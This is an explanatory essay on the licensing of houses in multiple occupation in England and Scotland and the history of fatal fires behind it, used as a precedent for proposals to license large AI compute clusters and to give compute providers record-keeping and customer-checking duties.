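# Licensing of overcrowded shared houses in Britain as a precedent for licensing large AI compute clusters

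## What a shared-house licence is and what a compute cluster is

In England, a landlord who lets a house to five or more people from more than one household usually needs a licence from the local council. The law calls such a home a house in multiple occupation, or HMO. The requirement is an example of mandatory licensing, which makes it an offence to operate something of a defined kind without first getting permission. Parliament set up the present system in the Housing Act 2004, after repeated fatal fires in shared houses, and it took effect in 2006. Governments now debate whether the operators of large AI compute clusters, the banks of linked chips on which companies build and run AI models, should need permission too.

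The shared-house licence is an obvious precedent for licensing compute clusters because it regulates a place and has been in use for twenty years. How useful it is as a precedent depends on what a council checks before it licenses a house, and on which company would take the landlord's role when several are involved in one cluster.

### The shared house

The government's short guide, *House in multiple occupation licence*, defines a house in multiple occupation (HMO) as a property rented by at least three people who share facilities such as the bathroom and kitchen but do not form one household. Arun District Council, a local authority on the south coast, counts a single person as one household, and also the members of one family living together, including cousins, foster children and a live-in nanny. It counts friends or students who share a tenancy as separate households.

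Five people who met through an advertisement rent the five bedrooms of an ordinary two-storey terraced house and share its kitchen and two bathrooms. The house holds five people and five households, so the landlord needs a licence. If two of the tenants were a couple, there would be four households but still five people, and the landlord would still need one. With only three tenants, the house would still be an HMO, but mandatory licensing would not apply. A family of five would be a single household, so the house would not be an HMO. Children of any age count towards the five, according to the housing charity Shelter's legal guide *HMO licence types and conditions*.

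The statutory definition is wider than this example. *A Practitioner's Guide to Housing Licensing and Enforcement* (Richardson, 2026) lists five ways a building can become an HMO, any one of which is enough. The most common is the "standard test", which covers homes where two or more households share a toilet, washing facilities or cooking facilities, or where the accommodation lacks one of these. The others cover flats in shared use, partly converted buildings, some older conversions into flats, and buildings that a council has declared to be HMOs. According to the government's guidance to councils, *Houses in multiple occupation and residential property licensing reform* (2019), a house can meet the standard test without any alteration to the building, because the test depends on how people use it.

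Mandatory licensing leaves out some of these buildings, such as purpose-built flats in blocks of three or more flats. A council can extend licensing to HMOs outside the national rule if it believes that a significant proportion of them are badly managed and are causing problems for residents or the public. This "additional licensing" requires a public consultation first. Many houses could come under one rule or the other. In *Multiple Occupation*, a written answer to Parliament, the housing minister Matthew Pennycook (2025) gave an estimate of 472,823 HMOs in England in 2023–24.

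### How a landlord gets a licence

The landlord, or a managing agent acting for the landlord, applies to the council. A first application must give the number of storeys, rooms, households and people, with details of safety precautions such as fire escapes. It must also disclose the record of anyone who will manage the house, including relevant unspent convictions, breaches of housing law and any licence that a council has refused or revoked. An applicant who knowingly or recklessly gives false information commits an offence. Councils have a legal duty to take reasonable steps to bring in applications.

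Applicants pay a fee, which each council sets. Section 63 of the *Housing Act 2004* allows a council to take account of all its licensing costs when it sets the fee. But Shelter reports that a 2018 judgment against the London borough of Richmond upon Thames limited the application fee to the cost of processing the application. A fee based on the cost of the whole scheme, including enforcement, was unlawful.

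The council then decides how many people the house can hold. Regulations set minimum standards for bathrooms, kitchens and fire safety equipment, and the council cannot treat a house as suitable for a given number of people if it falls short of the standard for that number. It can instead license the house for fewer people, or grant the licence on condition that the landlord installs what is missing. The council can also judge a house unsuitable on other grounds, even if it meets every minimum standard.

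A bedroom must measure at least 6.51 square metres for one person aged ten or over, 10.22 for two such people, and 4.64 for one child under ten. Floor space under a ceiling lower than 1.5 metres does not count, and a large living room cannot make up for a small bedroom. If one of the five bedrooms in the terraced house is a box room of six square metres, no adult may use it as a bedroom. A landlord whose rooms are too small when the rule first applies to the licence gets up to 18 months to comply.

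The licence holder and the manager must also both pass a "fit and proper person" test, by which the council decides whether it can trust them with the house. Under section 66 of the Act, the council must consider evidence of offences involving fraud, violence or drugs, certain sexual offences, unlawful discrimination in business, and breaches of housing law. It also considers the conduct of their associates if it thinks this relevant. This evidence does not automatically disqualify an applicant, but a banning order, which bars a person from letting property, does.

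The licence must also go to the most appropriate person available, and the council must presume that this is whoever controls the house. The notes on the *Housing Act 2004* (2004) by the Office of the Deputy Prime Minister, then the department in charge of housing, explain that this is meant to stop unfit landlords from applying through "front men". Finally, the council considers whether the people involved in managing the house are competent and whether the management structure and funding are suitable.

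A council can license a shared house without inspecting it first. Under the government's guidance, councils decide whether to visit a house or ask for its room sizes on paper, though a visit is likely to be necessary for the size rules to work. The Office of the Deputy Prime Minister explains that a council must also satisfy itself that a licensed house has no hazards it ought to act on. The council must do this as soon as possible but has up to five years from the first application, so a licence is weaker evidence of a house's condition than a tenant might suppose.

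Before granting the licence, the council sends a draft to the applicant and others with an interest in the property, such as a mortgage lender, and allows at least 14 days for comments. The law sets no deadline for the decision, but the recommended time for a simple case is four to six weeks. An applicant can appeal against a refusal or a condition to the First-tier Tribunal, a specialist court, within 28 days.

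#### Conditions, duration and renewal

A licence condition is a requirement attached to the licence, and breaching it is punishable. Under national conditions, the licence holder must send the council a gas safety certificate each year, keep a working smoke alarm on every storey with living accommodation, keep the electrical appliances and furniture safe, and give each occupant a written statement of the letting terms. The council may add conditions about how the landlord runs the house and what it contains. Nottingham City Council's *Licence Conditions for Houses in Multiple Occupation (HMO)* (2024) include a limit on how many people may live in each bedroom, listed floor by floor.

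The law limits the conditions a council can attach to a licence. A licence cannot bind anyone other than its holder without that person's consent, and it cannot change the terms of a tenancy, so a council cannot use one to cap rent. Shelter also cites a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court struck down as irrational a condition that allowed a bedroom to be used for only part of the year.

A licence lasts for at most five years. Royal Borough of Greenwich's *How long the licence lasts* gives five years as the usual term, with shorter licences where there is a history of mismanagement or enforcement action. Each licence covers one house, so a landlord with ten HMOs needs ten licences, and a buyer cannot take over the seller's licence. The last part of the Act, *Supplementary and final provisions*, requires every council to keep a register of current licences that the public can inspect. The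 register described in Birmingham City Council's *Public register of HMO licences* includes the names and addresses of licence holders and managing agents.

The holder must renew before the licence runs out. The renewal form asks for much less than the first one, essentially just the address, the contact details of the people responsible, and a statement about informing others with an interest in the property. The 2018 Richmond judgment also prevents councils from demanding more information than the regulations list. A council that wants to know what has happened to the house since the last application has to inspect it.

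### Registers, general duties and fire law

Registration is a lighter requirement than licensing, because those who register must be listed with an authority but don't need its permission to operate. England will soon have both. Under the scheme described in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Register your rental property service* (2026), most private landlords will have to register themselves and their properties, whether or not these are HMOs. Registration opens in the West Midlands on 15 December 2026, and the last regional deadline is in November 2027.

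Housing Hub's *Get ready* (2026), on a government campaign site, gives the fee as £65 a year for each property. The landlord enters the rent and the number of occupants, uploads safety certificates, and provides any HMO licence number. From this, officials learn where rented homes are and who lets them. The process does not involve deciding how many people the house can safely hold, which is the central decision in an HMO licence. The landlord of the five-tenant house will need to comply with both systems.

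A general duty of care differs from both because it applies without anyone having to apply or be listed. Reading Borough Council's *Houses in Multiple Occupation (HMOs)* explains that management regulations cover every HMO, including those too small to need a licence. Councils also have powers over hazards in any home, under a system that rates each hazard by the danger to the most vulnerable person who might live there. They must act on the most serious hazards and may act on the rest. The Act directs councils to use these powers for hazards in general, rather than rely on licence conditions.

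A licence mostly changes when the council can act and what it has to prove. With only a general duty, someone has to discover a fault first. Licensing requires the landlord to apply to the council before letting, and letting without a licence is an offence even if nobody has found anything wrong with the house.

A separate law on fire safety, the Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005, applies alongside the Housing Act. Shelter's *Fire safety in rented accommodation* describes how it works. The "responsible person", usually whoever controls the premises, must assess the risk of fire and keep the emergency routes clear. In most cases the fire and rescue authority enforces the Order, and it can prohibit the use of a building where the risk is serious. The Order does not cover single private homes, but Arun District Council's *Fire safety law* confirms that it covers the communal corridors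 and stairways of HMOs.

The hallway and stairs of the terraced house form its means of escape, the protected route by which occupants can leave a burning building, and they come under two regimes. The council cannot grant a licence unless it is satisfied with the fire precautions, and the fire authority can take action over the same staircase whether or not the house has a licence. The alarm and the staircase are shared safety systems, protections that serve everyone in a building and that no single tenant controls.

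The account so far covers England. Wales shares the 2004 Act, but the House of Commons Library's *Houses in multiple occupation (HMOs) England and Wales* records that the 2018 extension of licensing to buildings with fewer storeys was for England. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own, broader schemes. According to the Chartered Institute of Housing's *Understanding HMOs*, both license every HMO with three or more unrelated people. Northern Ireland's statute, *Licensing of Houses in multiple occupation* (2016), sets a licence term of five years or a shorter period of at least six months.

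### The compute cluster

A compute cluster is a large number of AI chips joined by fast networking so they can work on one task. A data centre is the building that houses the chips, with their power supply and cooling, and it may hold several clusters. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud firms could help enforce AI rules, puts the data centres behind advanced AI at tens of thousands of chips each, and the largest sites have grown since.

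Companies use clusters for two kinds of work. The first is the training run, which produces an AI model. The model starts as a very large set of numbers with more or less arbitrary values. The chips process a batch of examples, such as passages of text, and compare the model's predictions with what actually comes next. They then adjust each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and move on to the next batch. Thousands of chips divide this work and must exchange results continually, so the network matters as much as the chips. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a file, and this file is the trained model.

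Inference is the computation used to run a model after training. The operator loads the weights onto chips, a user sends a question, and the chips calculate an answer without changing the weights. The same cluster can do training or inference, and its operator can switch between them without moving any machines. In this respect a cluster is like the terraced house, whose legal status also depends on how it is used.

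A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a cluster in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training achieves 40% of this speed in practice. The cluster then works at 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it completes a training run of about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster half as fast could complete the same run in 200 days. Converting a rule from one unit to the other therefore requires specifying how long the cluster runs.

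The weights differ from everything else in the building because anyone with access can copy them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable disk drive. The cluster that trained it may have cost billions of pounds and cannot be moved. After training, the owner can run the model on other machines in another country, and the original cluster can be used for something else.

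### Who owns the building, the chips and the model

One company may own the whole cluster. Or a property firm may own the building, a cloud company may own the chips, and an AI developer may rent the chips to train a model. A fourth company may then pay for access to the model and build a product on it.

Renting is common because clusters are expensive to build. Heim and colleagues call the firms that supply the computing power "compute providers", and name Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the largest. In 2024, when they wrote, OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, Anthropic had arrangements with Amazon and Google, and Meta supplied much of its own computing power. They also count companies like Meta as compute providers, so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by treating its own use as an internal matter.

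Their proposal places duties on the legal entity that owns and operates data centres, and they say explicitly that the physical location is secondary. HMO licensing, by contrast, requires a separate licence for each address. Not every proposal to regulate AI through computing power would therefore license a cluster the way a council licenses a house, so it helps to sort AI rules by what they apply to.

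### Three levels of AI rule

A facility-level licence is permission to operate a particular site or cluster, and it is the closest equivalent to the HMO licence. The operator would hold it, and an inspector could examine the locks, the network access controls, the staff and the records of who uses the chips.

A model-level rule applies to a trained model. It targets model-level hazards, which are dangers that come from what a model can do or tends to do, wherever it runs. For example, a rule might ban the release of a model until it has passed certain tests. A developer-level rule is a legal duty on the company that builds models, whatever site it uses, such as a duty to report dangerous incidents or to keep its models' weights secure.

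A developer might rent a cluster in Leeds, train a model there, and then copy the weights to a second cluster in Manchester to serve its customers. Under facility-level licensing, each cluster's operator would need a licence, but neither licence would contain much about the model. A model-level approval would have to be valid in both cities. A developer-level duty would apply to the company throughout, even if it moved from both clusters to a third.

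The levels can work together. Heim and colleagues suggest, among other measures, that a compute provider could refuse service to a customer without a developer's licence, or decline to run a model without a licence of its own. The provider would then check compliance with rules that apply to somebody else. They judge that billing records and basic data on hardware use, which providers already have, would probably let providers work out how much computing a customer has used and whether the work was large-scale training. A provider cannot yet confirm what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

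A developer who rents chips resembles the tenant of a shared house more than the landlord. English law licenses the landlord but not the tenants, so a council can influence tenants' behaviour only indirectly, for example through a condition that the landlord take reasonable steps against antisocial behaviour. A cluster licence on the same pattern would bind the operator directly, and would affect the developer only through what the operator could see and refuse. Where one company owns the chips and also trains the model, it is both landlord and tenant, and the licence would at least apply to the right firm. But it would still only be a permission to run the building, unless the legislature added conditions about the model.

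## How repeated fires led Britain to license shared houses

The campaign to license shared houses grew out of two London fires at the start of the 1980s, but landlords in England did not need a licence until April 2006. In between, fires in shared houses killed well over a hundred people in a typical year, MPs and peers put forward several bills, and a government survey found that most of the buildings lacked a safe way out. Several serious accidents changed little in this case, so a serious accident involving a compute cluster may not be enough to bring in licensing.

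*Before Grenfell* (2023), by the historian Shane Ewen, gives the fullest account of the period, drawing on local newspapers, government files and parliamentary records. Ewen's open criticism of deregulation matters little for the facts of the fires, but it means his explanation of the delay needs checking against events in Scotland, and in England after the government changed in 1997.

### Kilburn, 1980

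In the early hours of 18 March 1980, fire broke out in a women's hostel in Kilburn, north London, run by nuns of Mother Teresa's order. The hostel was a three-storey terraced house with one staircase. Eight women died on the top floor and two others died later of their injuries. According to a local women's aid group, most of the dead had left violent homes and were waiting for the council to rehouse them. *The tragedy of the hidden homeless* (Ewen, 2020), an article for the firefighters' union, lists the names of the dead. The youngest was an 18-year-old volunteer on her first night shift.

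London Fire Brigade had inspected the building a month before the fire and recommended enclosing the staircase, the only way out, but the owners had not yet done the work. The nuns held a licence for ten beds, granted the year before, but firefighters found twenty-one beds occupied. The first of these fires therefore happened in a house that already had a licence of some kind, which makes Kilburn better evidence for inspection than for licensing.

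A court acquitted a resident accused of starting the fire. In early 1981 the inquest jury returned a verdict of unlawful killing and asked the government to urgently clarify the law on means of escape. The coroner, David Paul, complained that during the government's review "the spur and urgency of this newsworthy tragedy lost its impetus".

The government's response was limited. It refused to bring hostels under the Fire Precautions Act 1971, which already covered hotels and boarding houses. It also gave councils a duty to ensure that the largest HMOs had means of escape, but set the qualifying floor area so high that the Kilburn hostel would not have been covered. Nick Beacock, director of the Campaign for the Homeless and Roofless (CHAR), a lobby group, predicted "further tragedies".

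### Clanricarde Gardens, 1981

The next fire, in December 1981, gutted three converted Victorian houses in Clanricarde Gardens, Notting Hill, and killed eight people. The landlord had divided the houses into 56 bedsits, which are single rooms let separately. Nobody knew how many people lived there. The landlord said 53, firefighters at the scene estimated between 150 and 200, and the housekeeper later said 93.

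Alistair McIntosh, head of the housing organisation HQN, has described the building based on the ombudsman's report and the coroner's summing-up. The landlord had blocked off two of the street doors to create extra flats, which left only one way in and out. Fire extinguishers propped open some of the fire doors, which helped the fire spread. Firefighters had to rescue people from windowsills. Investigators also found combustible partition walls and unprotected staircases.

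The council, Kensington and Chelsea, kept no register of HMOs, although they made up between a quarter and a third of the borough's housing. The local government ombudsman later found it guilty of maladministration for failing over several years to follow up complaints. With a register, the council would have known how many HMOs were in the borough, but it would have learned less about this one, because the tenants had been complaining about it all along.

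At the inquest, the jury returned a verdict of death by misadventure. The coroner, Paul Knapman, declined to recommend any safety measures because he saw no way to require expensive precautions and keep rooms cheap. Michael O'Dwyer of the North Kensington Law Centre, who represented bereaved families, called the decision an outrage. Twenty-five of the tenants, who had little prospect of a council home, accepted other rooms from the same landlord, some of them in the house next to the burnt-out building.

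The fire at Clanricarde Gardens started an organised campaign. In *Government is risking another fatal fire by deregulating HMO accommodation*, an article for Shelter, Deborah Garvie (2024) writes that the push for HMO licensing began "in earnest" with that fire. Beacock went on to found the Campaign for Bedsit Rights, which worked solely on this issue. CHAR and the Institution of Environmental Health Officers, the professional body for council housing inspectors, sent the government a joint proposal for national licensing. They calculated that the scheme would pay for itself, but George Young, the junior environment minister, rejected it, citing its cost.

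### The bills of the 1980s

The campaigners then turned to Parliament. Backbench MPs can introduce private members' bills, but these get only a few hours of debate, usually on Fridays, and opponents can block one by talking until the time runs out. Jim Marshall, Labour MP for Leicester South, came sixth in the ballot for this debating time and used his place to introduce a bill on shared houses. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1983), the official record of the debate, records his aims.

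The bill would have required councils to inspect their districts at least once every two years and keep a register of HMOs. An owner who failed to register would have committed an offence. The bill set standards for the number of occupants, fire precautions, heating and water. If a house could not meet these standards at reasonable expense, the council would have had to end its use as an HMO and rehouse the occupants. The bill would not have required HMOs to be licensed.

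Marshall argued mainly that most councils were not using their existing powers. Of the 366 housing authorities in England, 44 ran a registration scheme, and 12 of those schemes only collected information. He cited a survey by the Institution of Environmental Health Officers that found 85% of 139,000 HMOs below a satisfactory standard. His own city, Leicester, had been inspecting regularly for several years. Westminster council, which had no scheme, supported the bill even though it expected to need 16 or 17 more officers.

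Some Conservatives also supported the bill, including Brandon Rhys-Williams, who had watched the rescue at Clanricarde Gardens, in his constituency. The bill passed its second reading, the first main vote, in February 1983. It lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the general election, and the new government did not revive it.

Peers tried again the following January. In Hansard (1984), Lord Dean of Beswick said that official fire statistics showed 550 deaths in HMOs between 1978 and 1981, and that only 17 councils in England and Wales had ever used a control order, which let a council take over the running of a house. The minister, Lord Skelmersdale, replied that councils' powers were wide enough and should stay optional.

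The figures quoted in these debates conflict. A Conservative MP told the Commons in 1983 that 282 people died in HMO fires in 1979, which is more than half of Lord Dean's total for four years. The two figures probably cover different kinds of building. Even Lord Dean's total, which gives the lower annual average, comes to nearly 140 deaths a year.

#### Gloucester Place and the survey

In November 1984 a fire in a five-storey bed-and-breakfast in Gloucester Place, Westminster, killed a Bangladeshi woman, Mrs Karim, and her two children. The family had lived for nine months in one room at the top of an unenclosed staircase. Firefighters found as many as seven people sleeping in a room, and rescued a baby from a cot in a bathroom. One resident who tried to fight the fire found every extinguisher empty. The landlord had received £356,000 of public money in rent for housing homeless families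 from the neighbouring borough of Camden.

Up to seventy homeless people then occupied Camden Town Hall for three weeks, until the council agreed to give them permanent homes. This was the quickest result anyone got from any of these fires, and it came from the council rather than ministers.

Knapman was again the coroner, and this time he wrote to the Home Office, which was responsible for fire, suggesting changes in the law on fire precautions and means of escape in HMOs (Hansard, 1985). The environment department, which was responsible for housing, received similar representations. The Home Office minister replied that the two departments were studying them together.

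The Housing Act 1985 let councils set up registration schemes, but few did. It also created a test of whether a house was fit for its number of occupants, though the test did not at first cover means of escape from fire.

By then the government had commissioned its own research. The *1985 Physical and Social Survey of Houses in Multiple Occupation in England and Wales*, by Andrew Thomas and A. Hedges, found that 81% of HMOs lacked satisfactory means of escape, as did more than 90% of privately owned ones. Earlier evidence had come from fires, complaints and a professional body with an interest in more inspection. The survey came from the department that would have to write the law, and it described the whole stock of houses, including those that had never had a fire. When MPs asked whether legislation would follow, the environment minister John Patten replied that there were "no present plans"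 (Hansard, *Houses in Multiple Occupation*).

Supporters brought a bill to the House of Lords in 1986. One of them calculated that an environmental health officer could inspect 20 HMOs in three weeks, or 300 in a 45-week working year, so about 600 officers could inspect all the unsatisfactory houses in a year (Hansard, 1986). That implies around 180,000 such houses. That year a man died in a hostel fire in Pontypridd, and the all-party Welsh Affairs Committee unanimously called for urgent legislation.

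In February 1987 the Commons debated another private member's bill to set standards for shared houses and oblige councils to enforce them. It came second on the day's list, behind a bill that both sides supported. According to Hansard (1987), Conservative MPs spoke for 156 minutes on that first bill and Labour MPs for 52. The government sent Richard Tracey, its minister for sport, to say that it would not help the second bill, and the time ran out. In October supporters presented another bill with the same aim (Hansard, 1987), but it did not become law either.

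### Blackpool, Scarborough and the refusal of 1995

In 1988 a fire in a Blackpool hostel killed three children and two adults from one family. The Department of Social Security, which paid welfare benefits, used the hostel to house unemployed families. Newspapers reported that children had smashed windows and climbed onto ledges to escape the smoke.

Shortly afterwards the government published a ten-page consultation paper in which it rejected licensing and proposed a narrower definition of an HMO. By Ewen's account, that definition would have halved the number of houses that existing safeguards protected. Even the Conservative-controlled Association of District Councils objected that the paper contradicted the government's own evidence.

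In 1991 the National Consumer Council backed the campaign by publishing *Deathtrap Housing*, which called for mandatory licensing. *Deathtrap Housing* treated tenants as consumers buying a dangerous product, often without knowing the danger. This suited a government that had presented its housing policy as a matter of consumer choice, and the press took notice. Ministers allowed councils to charge for registration that year and issued guidance on standards in 1992. According to government figures, HMO fires killed an average of 168 people a year in the five years to 1991. A 1993 review of fire law nevertheless rejected licensing because it conflicted with the policy of deregulation.

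In May 1994 a woman and a two-year-old child died in a fire at a hostel for benefit claimants in Scarborough. The council had ordered the owner to upgrade the means of escape, but the owner failed to comply and the hostel stayed open. Of all these fires, Scarborough makes the clearest case for licensing. Under a licensing system, the council could have withheld permission until the work was done, and the owner would have lost rent during the delay.

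John Major, the prime minister, told the Commons that his government would look into the feasibility of licensing shared houses. In July, 61 MPs signed a motion, *Licensing of Houses in multiple occupation*, which called for a statutory system. According to the motion, 175 people died in fires in these houses in 1992, accounting for 40% of all deaths from fires in the home.

The government consulted, and 76% of those who replied wanted a compulsory scheme. But in 1995 the government concluded that a national, mandatory licensing system "cannot be justified", citing cost and bureaucracy. In April 1996, during the passage of the next housing bill, the Labour MP Nick Raynsford proposed a clause that would have let ministers introduce mandatory licensing later by order, without a new Act (Hansard, *National licensing scheme for houses in multiple occupation*). The Housing Act 1996 instead gave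 landlords a general duty of care and let ministers draw up model registration schemes, which councils could adopt or ignore. Labour's manifesto for the 1997 election promised "a proper system of licensing".

### Glasgow, 1999

Scotland had taken a different route. In 1988 the Scottish Office, then the government department for Scotland, asked councils how they used their powers over HMOs. Councils replied that the powers were difficult to use, and most strongly favoured licensing. Ministers had no room in the legislative timetable for a new housing law, so in 1991 they used the Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982, which already let councils license various activities. A short order added running an HMO with more than four residents to the list. The minister stressed that each council could choose whether to use this power (Hansard, 1991).

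Glasgow was still relying on a registration scheme from 1988 when a fire in a basement flat at 6 Melrose Street killed James Fraser and Daniel Heron, both aged 20, on 4 March 1999. Only Fraser was a student, though people often call it a student fire. Heron worked for a bank, and the third tenant, who survived, was a labourer. The sheriff, a Scottish judge, held a public inquiry into the deaths and set out his findings in *Determination into the Deaths of James Fraser and Daniel Heron* (McFarlane, 2001).

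The three friends had moved in about four days earlier. On the evening before the fire, Fraser told his mother that the flat had no smoke alarms, and she arranged to bring some the next day. The only alarm lay on the refrigerator, unassembled and without a battery. Metal bars covered every window, building materials blocked the back exit, and none of the doors was fire-resistant. A cigarette probably started the fire in the bedroom where Fraser and Heron were sleeping. McFarlane found that working alarms might have saved both men and that fire-resistant doors might have saved Fraser. A battery alarm cost about £5, and a wired system about £100 with installation.

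The landlord owned or had an interest in at least a dozen properties. Glasgow had refused him permission to use the Melrose Street buildings for multiple occupation, and he had lost his appeal in 1987, but he kept letting them. He had also received a registration form in about 1988, but the flat was unregistered. Most HMOs in the city were also unregistered because most landlords ignored the scheme, even though this was an offence.

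Registration also let landlords rent out a property before registering it, because they had 28 days to register after it came into multiple occupation. The flat had previously been let to only two people, too few for Glasgow's scheme, so the 28 days began with the new tenancy on 28 February. On the night of the fire, the landlord still had more than three weeks left. McFarlane found that the landlord had never intended to register, but one who did could have let the same flat in the same condition and been within the rules. Licensing closes this gap because a landlord must have the licence before letting the property.

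#### The Scottish order

The new Scottish Parliament approved compulsory licensing the following year. McFarlane recorded that the Scottish Executive, the devolved government, had treated it as a priority because of the fire. His account is second-hand, since no minister gave evidence to his inquiry, but the timing fits: licensing began nineteen months after the deaths. The prosecutor at the inquiry also credited the two families and reporters on the *Evening Times* and *The Herald*.

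The order, *The Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982 (Licensing of Houses in Multiple Occupation)* (2000), made it an offence for an owner to let an HMO without a licence and set a maximum fine of £5,000. Council officers gained the power, with a warrant, to search houses they suspected of operating without one. To spread the work, the order brought houses in by size:

| From | Houses that needed a licence |
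|---|---|
| 1 October 2000 | six or more residents |
| 1 October 2001 | five or more |
| 1 October 2002 | four or more |
| 1 October 2003 | three or more |

In each case the residents had to come from more than two families. Councils had twelve months to decide an application instead of the usual six, and an owner who applied before the start date could keep letting while waiting for a decision. The fire in the Melrose Street flat hastened the law, but the flat had only three tenants, so it would have been in the last group to need a licence, from October 2003.

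The landlord later went to prison for 30 months for lying to the inquiry. The Herald's *Rogue landlord Harpal Singh behind student fire death flat banned renting properties* reports that some seventeen years after he gave evidence, he controlled 14 properties without a licence. Council officers found that the flats lacked basic fire safety measures.

### The Housing Act 2004

England moved more slowly, even though the government wanted the law. According to *HMO Licensing*, by the residents' network National HMO Lobby, ministers published a consultation paper in 1999, two years after the manifesto promise. Northern Ireland introduced a compulsory registration scheme early in 2004, and the Housing Act for England and Wales followed later that year.

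Licensing was one part of a large government bill. Estates Gazette's *MPs poised to pass Housing Bill after Commons debate* gave more prominence to the information packs that home sellers would have to prepare than to licensing. The bill also changed the rules for council tenants buying their homes. Unlike the bills of the 1980s, it had government time and a government majority, so opponents could not block it by talking until time ran out on a Friday. Some landlords and their representatives complained in the press about red tape. Around the same time, a hostel fire in Birmingham killed four people.

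The Act required a licence for HMOs of three or more storeys with five or more occupants. It could not take effect without detailed regulations, which ministers laid before Parliament on 22 February 2006. Mandatory licensing began in England on 6 April, nine years after the manifesto and twenty-six years after the Kilburn fire.

### Why the deaths did not produce a law sooner

Ewen's explanation is political. The Conservative governments of 1979 to 1997 wanted a larger private rental market with fewer rules, and they distrusted councils, which would have had to run the licences. Ministers gave reasons of this kind each time they refused licensing, which supports his explanation. But Labour took seven years to pass an Act it had promised and two more to bring it into force, while Scotland began licensing nineteen months after the fire. Politics cannot account for that difference, because Labour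 was also in government in Scotland.

Scotland licensed HMOs sooner than England largely because an existing Act let Scottish ministers make an activity licensable by order, with a single vote in Parliament. English ministers had no such power over HMOs. Raynsford's 1996 clause would have given it to them, but it did not become law, so they had to wait for a full housing bill. A legislature that expects to license compute clusters one day could shorten the delay by creating the power to do so before it is needed.

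Small measures also reduced the pressure for licensing. When Lord Dean asked in 1984 what the government was doing, Lord Skelmersdale cited a grant for fire escapes, an order under review, a code of guidance due that year, and a wider review of fire law. These gave the government a respectable answer, but none required landlords to get permission before filling a house.

The people who died were homeless women, low-paid migrants and families on benefits, who had little influence. Few newspapers reported the Kilburn verdict, and the national press largely ignored Gloucester Place. In November 1987 a fire at King's Cross Underground station killed 31 people and led to a public inquiry and major changes in safety on public transport. HMO fires were killing more than five times as many people every year, in dozens of separate incidents, but none of the English fires described here led to a similar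 inquiry.

Coroners were in the best position to connect one fire with the next, but they did not do so consistently. Paul asked for a clearer law in 1981. Knapman declined to recommend anything after Clanricarde Gardens and changed his mind only after a second fire in his district. Coroners could write to ministers but could not make them act, and the 1985 letter produced only a promise to study it. The inquests were more useful as a record, because they established under oath that staircases were open and extinguishers empty, and campaigners could then quote this in Parliament.

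The 1985 survey made it implausible that the fires were isolated bad luck, yet the government that had paid for it waited for years and then refused to introduce licensing. Studies had more effect once ministers had already decided to act. In 1998 government research supported a new code of practice and recommended a mix of education and enforcement. Shelter investigated HMOs that housed asylum seekers, found unacceptable fire risks in more than 80% of them, and gave the results to an inquest into the death of a Roma woman who had tried to save her children from a fire.

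The campaigners' main contribution was to have a proposal ready each time. Chris Holmes, later a director of CHAR, had helped to draft the 1983 bill, and by 1984 ministers had a proposal for a self-financing national licence. When the campaigners could not persuade the government, they lobbied individual councils, with some success in Birmingham, Bristol and Southampton, and these local schemes gave Labour models to copy. After 1997 ministers involved the homelessness charities Shelter and Crisis in designing the national policy.

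## The case for licensing the compute cluster

Supporters of regulating AI through its hardware argue that a building that uses as much electricity as a town is easier for a regulator to find than an algorithm or a data file. The biggest training runs need buildings like that, and few companies can pay for them. A government that knows where these buildings are can decide who may run them and on what terms.

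Most researchers who have worked out this position in detail want the firms that own the chips to keep records, check their customers and turn some of them away, but they don't ask for the building to be licensed. Legislators have had other reasons to regulate data centres. Singapore passed a licensing law for them in October 2026, after a run of outages that included a cooling failure that stopped bank payments for half a day.

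### Why start with the chips

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the standard argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects. Authorities can detect large collections of chips, count them and keep them from particular users. Supply is also concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

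Most developers rent computing power because demand for it has grown so fast. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, cite a 55-million-fold increase since 2010 in the computation used for training, which outpaced the fall in hardware prices. They add that more computation typically brings more capability. If so, a safety regulator most needs to know about the customers who use the most computation, and a fairly small number of suppliers can identify them.

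There are far fewer data centres to inspect than shared houses. Singapore has about 70 data centres (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*), and most of those do ordinary computing. England has nearly half a million HMOs. A regulator with a few dozen inspectors could visit every large data centre in a country each year, which no English council could do for its shared houses.

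Large data centres are also easier to find than unlicensed HMOs. A shared house looks like the house next door, and most of Glasgow's landlords ignored the registration scheme. A data centre needs a connection to the electricity grid, and Clark (2026) notes in *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs, that getting permission for one can take years in Britain. Officials would also notice anyone building on the scale now planned. The government has named five areas that can support data centres of more than 500 megawatts (MW), and one planned campus in Northumberland will cost £10 billion.

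Governments can also refuse permission to build data centres. Lee reports that Thailand froze approvals for new ones in 2026 while it drew up national standards. It did so because of pressure on electricity, water and land, but a state that can stop construction for those reasons could stop it for others.

Although a compute cluster is visible, nobody can tell from the outside whether its chips are training a new model, running an old one or storing files. The regulator needs information from inside the building, and under the proposals it would seek this from the company that operates the chips.

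### Four jobs for the operator

Heim and colleagues argue that self-reporting is weak because governments learn about the most advanced AI development largely from the developers, who have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing. When they wrote in 2024, neither the American executive order on AI nor the draft European AI Act had a practical system of random inspections or evidence-gathering. A firm that rents out chips is an intermediary between the developer and the state, and could act as "a first line of detection".

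They give such firms four roles, including securer and record keeper. As securers, the firms would protect the model weights, the training data and the developer's algorithms from theft, and protect large AI services from attacks that could disrupt many other services at once. As record keepers, they would record how much computing power each customer uses. Officials could use these records to check for suspected breaches of a reporting rule, and investigators could use them to trace an incident to a real person or company.

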